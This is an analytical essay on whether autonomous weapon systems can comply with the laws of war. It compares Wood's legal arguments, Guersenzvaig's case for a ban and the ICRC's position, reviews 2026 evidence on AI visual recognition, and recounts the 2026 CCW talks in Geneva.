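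The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The machine therefore needs to recognize raised hands, a white flag or a weapon on the ground, rather than work out what anyone is thinking. This is a good reply to the claim that only a being with emotions could respect a surrender.

For unconscious soldiers, who give no signal, Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a trial after the Second World War and says that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A soldier clearing a trench can see that an enemy is unconscious, but the law doesn't expect a pilot strafing the same trench to know this, because he can't see it. Wood thinks that what we can expect of an AWS likewise depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

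He accepts one limit, that nobody may fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. An autonomous weapon must therefore have some minimal ability to recognize people who are out of the fight, or its commander must use it in a way that spares them, for example by limiting it to a single strike. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about a wounded tank crew in the desert. But an army could reduce its duties by sending a weapon that can detect very little, unless the rule on precautions in the choice of weapons prevents it.

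Fighters in civil wars may look like civilians, who may themselves carry guns. Wood replies that the machine should hold fire, as a soldier should, until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. He suggests checking whether a person is armed and pointing the weapon at friendly troops or protected people, and thinks object recognition can do both. These checks would miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and many of those who plant bombs, but missing them would not directly kill civilians.

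Wood's proposal is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for contextual awareness. In Human Rights Watch's toy-gun example, a child who pointed a toy at the soldier could meet both of its conditions. So Guersenzvaig's factual premise still holds for weapons that attack people who are not in uniform.

### The command-centre case

Wood tests his view on an enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are usually civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work next door during office hours. He assumes the target is valuable enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

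The attacker can use either a precision-guided bomb or a small autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb would kill everyone in the building and put the neighbours at a small risk. The drone recognizes combat dress very reliably but is less reliable at recognizing carried weapons. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the commander knows in advance that it would kill three to five civilians as well as every soldier inside.

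On these numbers the drone saves up to seven civilians and at worst none. Since the bomb would be lawful, Wood concludes that the drone is lawful too. He also argues that the commander would normally be obliged to choose the drone, because the law requires attackers to use the means that minimize harm to civilians.

The obvious objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near a military target, whereas the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots her. Wood asks who has broken the law in the second case, and when. He says the commander does not break it at launch, because he directs the drone at the command centre, which is a military objective. Nor does the drone break it when it fires, because an attack in law is an act, and a drone performs no acts but only carries out a process that the commander started. Wood adds that if the commander is at fault for using a weapon that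 cannot tell soldiers from civilians, he would be even more at fault for using the bomb, which cannot distinguish between targets at all.

This is a clever argument, but it depends on calling the building the target, when the drone would shoot people rather than demolish the building. If the commander instead sent in soldiers with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing they would kill several cleaners, few people would accept that he had aimed only at the building. Even the claim about the bomb is disputed. Wood notes that some scholars, and the International Criminal Court, would say the bomb violates the principle too if killing the civilians is the only way to destroy the centre. He rejects this view because it would reward armies for hiding behind civilians.

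The case is a problem for Guersenzvaig's claim that deploying autonomous weapons would not keep harm to non-combatants as low as possible. Here, deploying them would keep harm that low, or at least no higher than the alternative would. This strengthens the rule-utilitarian argument for permitting some uses of autonomous weapons instead of banning them all.

Guersenzvaig could reply that armies with such drones would attack buildings they would otherwise have left alone. He could also say that the example avoids his main concerns by assuming that the commander knows roughly how many mistakes the drone will make, that the drone stays in one building, and that the only alternative is a bomb that kills everyone. His argument was about roaming machines whose judgement nobody could trust. The example therefore shows that an AWS with poor discrimination could sometimes be the better choice, but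 not that armies in 2018 had one they could use this way.

### The Red Cross's position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organization that promotes international humanitarian law, is much stricter. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that the rules on discrimination, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and that people must decide whether an attack is lawful rather than leave that decision to a machine.

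Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The commander must therefore assess in advance "any and all possible strikes", across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. The assessment is especially hard when the targets are people, since a soldier can surrender or fall wounded between the launch and the strike.

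Wood and the ICRC agree that the law binds people, and that commanders must understand their weapons. They differ on what a commander has to assess. Wood treats the whole deployment as one attack on the command centre, so harm to the cleaners is part of the attack's expected harm. If the commander must instead make sure that every possible strike is lawful, he would struggle to justify using the drone, because he expects it to aim some of its strikes at cleaners.

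Wood and the ICRC also disagree about unpredictable weapons. Wood asks whether a system is predictable enough for a given mission. The ICRC holds that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful per se, if its user cannot understand or predict what it will do. It gives the example of machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation.

The ICRC's position partly supports Guersenzvaig's argument, because under it even an AWS that recognized things very accurately would need a person to judge the context. But it doesn't support his conclusion that AWSs in general are illegal. The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit unpredictable AWSs and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, including by keeping them away from civilians. Under such a treaty, a weapon that shoots down missiles over an empty sea could remain lawful.

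To support acting early, the ICRC points out that states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding lasers, before armies used them widely, whereas they at first only restricted anti-personnel mines and banned them later. These precedents are encouraging but fit Guersenzvaig's argument imperfectly. He objected to autonomous weapons because they made mistakes, which engineers can reduce, whereas states banned blinding lasers for their intended effect, which better engineering would only have made more reliable.

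## What machines can recognise in 2026 and what governments have decided

### Questions about pictures

In 2018 Guersenzvaig could point to software that found the sausage on a pizza but could not work out that the pizza wasn't vegetarian. That example is out of date, because general-purpose AI models now accept a picture and a question together, and the best of them usually answer correctly even when the question takes some common sense.

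The evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Google designed to expose these models' mistakes. It contains 544 questions that people find easy and that a leading model would look absurd for getting wrong. Some are text only and others include a picture, such as one that asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each group of questions was based on one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so these scores may understate how well the best models do on easy questions in general.

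The scores fall when a model has to be right every time. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five models averaged 86%. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score on this stricter measure was 18.6%. The weaker models matter here because a small drone can carry only limited computing hardware, so the model it runs on board will probably be worse than the best one available.

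Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Arkin hoped that a robot could hold fire until it was sure. Waiting may well help if the robot gets a better view in the meantime, but it will help much less if the robot only spends longer analysing the same poor image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception.

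People misread pictures too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement by asking how the objects in a scene are arranged after something has moved. On questions about real images, such as which of two things is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether things were within a certain distance, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, the results count against holding machines to a standard of perfection that people don't meet.

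This evidence reveals little about contextual awareness, the most important of Sharkey's three objections. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) is more relevant. It gave 24 models 522 tasks that call for intuitive judgements about images, and sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. In 53% of them, the model misperceived something visible. In 41%, it failed to infer something the image did not show, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Faulty logic accounted for 5%.

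Assuming every model tried every task, the models failed about two-thirds of their first attempts. That figure combines strong and weak models, so it doesn't show how well the best would do. But a weapon would also have to infer a motive from what is visible to decide whether a man with a rifle is about to attack, and models clearly still get such inferences wrong.

Different models also tend to fail in the same way. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. An army that used a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer mistakes than it might expect. Copies of a single model would probably share even more errors, since a scene that causes an error in one drone may cause the same error in every drone running the same software.

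These tests do not measure battlefield identification, since a question about coffee mugs involves no smoke, no shaking camera and nobody trying to deceive the model. Wood gives more direct evidence in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, writing that machines can reliably recognize signs of surrender and that some existing autonomous platforms already do. But a commander would need to know how often the machine fails under the conditions of the mission, including at least how many combatants it misses and how many civilians it mistakes for combatants.

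### One classifier in two places

Even with both numbers, the commander could not say whether the machine discriminates well enough without knowing who is in the area. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A classifier correctly flags 99% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. If there are C combatants and N civilians, the share of flagged people who really are combatants is

0.99C / (0.99C + 0.05N)

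An army uses this classifier in a village where a few fighters live among many civilians, and then on a front line that most civilians have left.

| | Village | Front line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combatants present | 20 | 980 |
| Civilians present | 980 | 20 |
| Combatants flagged | about 20 | about 970 |
| Civilians flagged | 49 | 1 |
| Share of those flagged who are combatants | 29% | 99.9% |

In the village, a weapon that fired at everyone it flagged would shoot more than twice as many civilians as combatants. On the front line, it would shoot one civilian and about 970 combatants. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for 95% of the people flagged in the village to be combatants.

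So whether a machine can discriminate has no single answer, even when its error rates are known. This supports Wood's view that the legal question should be about particular uses. It also suggests a better version of Guersenzvaig's argument about roaming. If a weapon drifts from the front line into a village, its software and error rates stay the same, but most of the people it flags are now civilians, and the machine might not detect the change.

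The example assumes the same error rates in both places, which favours the machine. Fighters in the village may dress like everyone else, and farmers carry long tools, so the real rates there would probably be worse. The 99.9% figure for the front line is also less reassuring than it sounds, because each of the 20 civilians still there faces the same 5% risk as each civilian in the village.

### What autonomous weapons attack now

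Armies mostly avoid this problem at present by not using AWSs to pick out people. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They use most of them only where no civilians are present, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator watches almost all AWSs in real time and can intervene. Mines are a crude exception. They fit the definition of an AWS because a person sets them and the victim then triggers them, but nobody supervises them.

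This practice counts against Guersenzvaig's claim that roaming is intrinsic to autonomous weapons. It is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's prediction that people would keep setting the area in which the weapons operate. But the ICRC also reports a recent trend towards loosening the limits on where armies use these weapons and what they attack with them. It is worried about swarms and the use of AI in choosing targets too.

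Loosening the limits on targets would bring back the problem of context even for weapons that never target people. A warship is a military objective by its nature, so a weapon can largely rely on its shape or radar signature. A lorry or a house becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, and a lorry carrying shells may look identical to one carrying flour. The ICRC points out that a general target profile is badly suited to such contextual cues.

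Ukraine is the war most often cited as a sign of change, but it is easy to overstate what is happening there. Wood writes that a broad range of increasingly autonomous systems is in wide use in the war. "Increasingly autonomous" can describe systems that are not AWS, however. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone is not an AWS merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

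Some weapons in current wars seem to choose their own targets. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East among the conflicts where the use of lethal autonomous weapons is causing alarm. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have used drones that strike independently in some instances but have not rolled them out widely. Activists who want a treaty have little reason to play down how far the weapons have spread, which makes this more believable.

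### Have soldiers stopped wearing uniforms?

Guersenzvaig predicted that soldiers would take off their uniforms once their enemies had effective weapons that searched for uniforms. Most AWSs attack equipment, and if drones that choose their own human targets are still rare, few soldiers have had this reason to change clothes. The fact that armies still wear uniforms in 2026 therefore neither refutes nor supports his prediction.

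Guerrillas in civilian clothes would not confirm the prediction either. Wood notes that some fighters deliberately avoid recognizable emblems and that others have no uniforms. Both were true long before machine recognition. Human drone pilots also look for uniforms, so even a soldier who changed clothes to hide from drones might be hiding from a person. Confirming the prediction would require troops who kept their uniforms when facing drones with human pilots but abandoned them when facing drones that chose their own targets.

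### The UN talks from 2018 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons throughout this period, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its parties affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and UN General Assembly resolutions in 2023 and 2024 repeated the point. This did not settle the main dispute, because Guersenzvaig and his legal opponents already agreed that the law applies but disagreed about what it forbids.

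In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", which can mean a treaty or something weaker. The experts had to work by consensus and without prejudging which it would be. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, which chaired the group, presented a draft known as the rolling text and kept revising it from 2024. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported it.

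The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to turn that support into a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting them. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

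Most governments wanted binding rules. The News International puts the number at around 100, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The higher figure must include countries outside the convention, which has fewer than 130 parties. The campaigners counted only about a dozen opponents, but these included the United States, Russia and Israel, which make and use a large share of these weapons.

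The United States and Russia both opposed negotiations on legally binding rules. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported on the conference's first day, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that they would. ABC News attributes their opposition to a wish for more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the proposal was weakened. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of the events he describes took place in private. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all of the proposal's operative parts. On Friday, treaty supporters began making concessions, and the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding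 elements".

At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained an offer to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week, but he says Russia forced these last changes.

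The parties adopted the result on November 21, 2026. They will spend up to two years developing an instrument by consensus, and they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

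This falls far short of the ban or moratorium that Guersenzvaig asked for. Governments have chosen to continue the discussion without a moratorium, so armies can keep fielding the weapons. Russia's objection also led to the removal of the only words in the text that pointed towards a prohibition.

Even supporters of a treaty now tend to want something narrower than Guersenzvaig's ban on all autonomous weapons. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. This is close to the ICRC's proposal, and it fits Guersenzvaig's evidence better than a full ban would. Drones that choose human targets have already been used, but if they are still uncommon, a prohibition on them could also come before their use becomes general.

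Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to leave the convention and start a separate process, according to The News International. Supporters of the landmine treaty did this successfully in the 1990s. A treaty made this way would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
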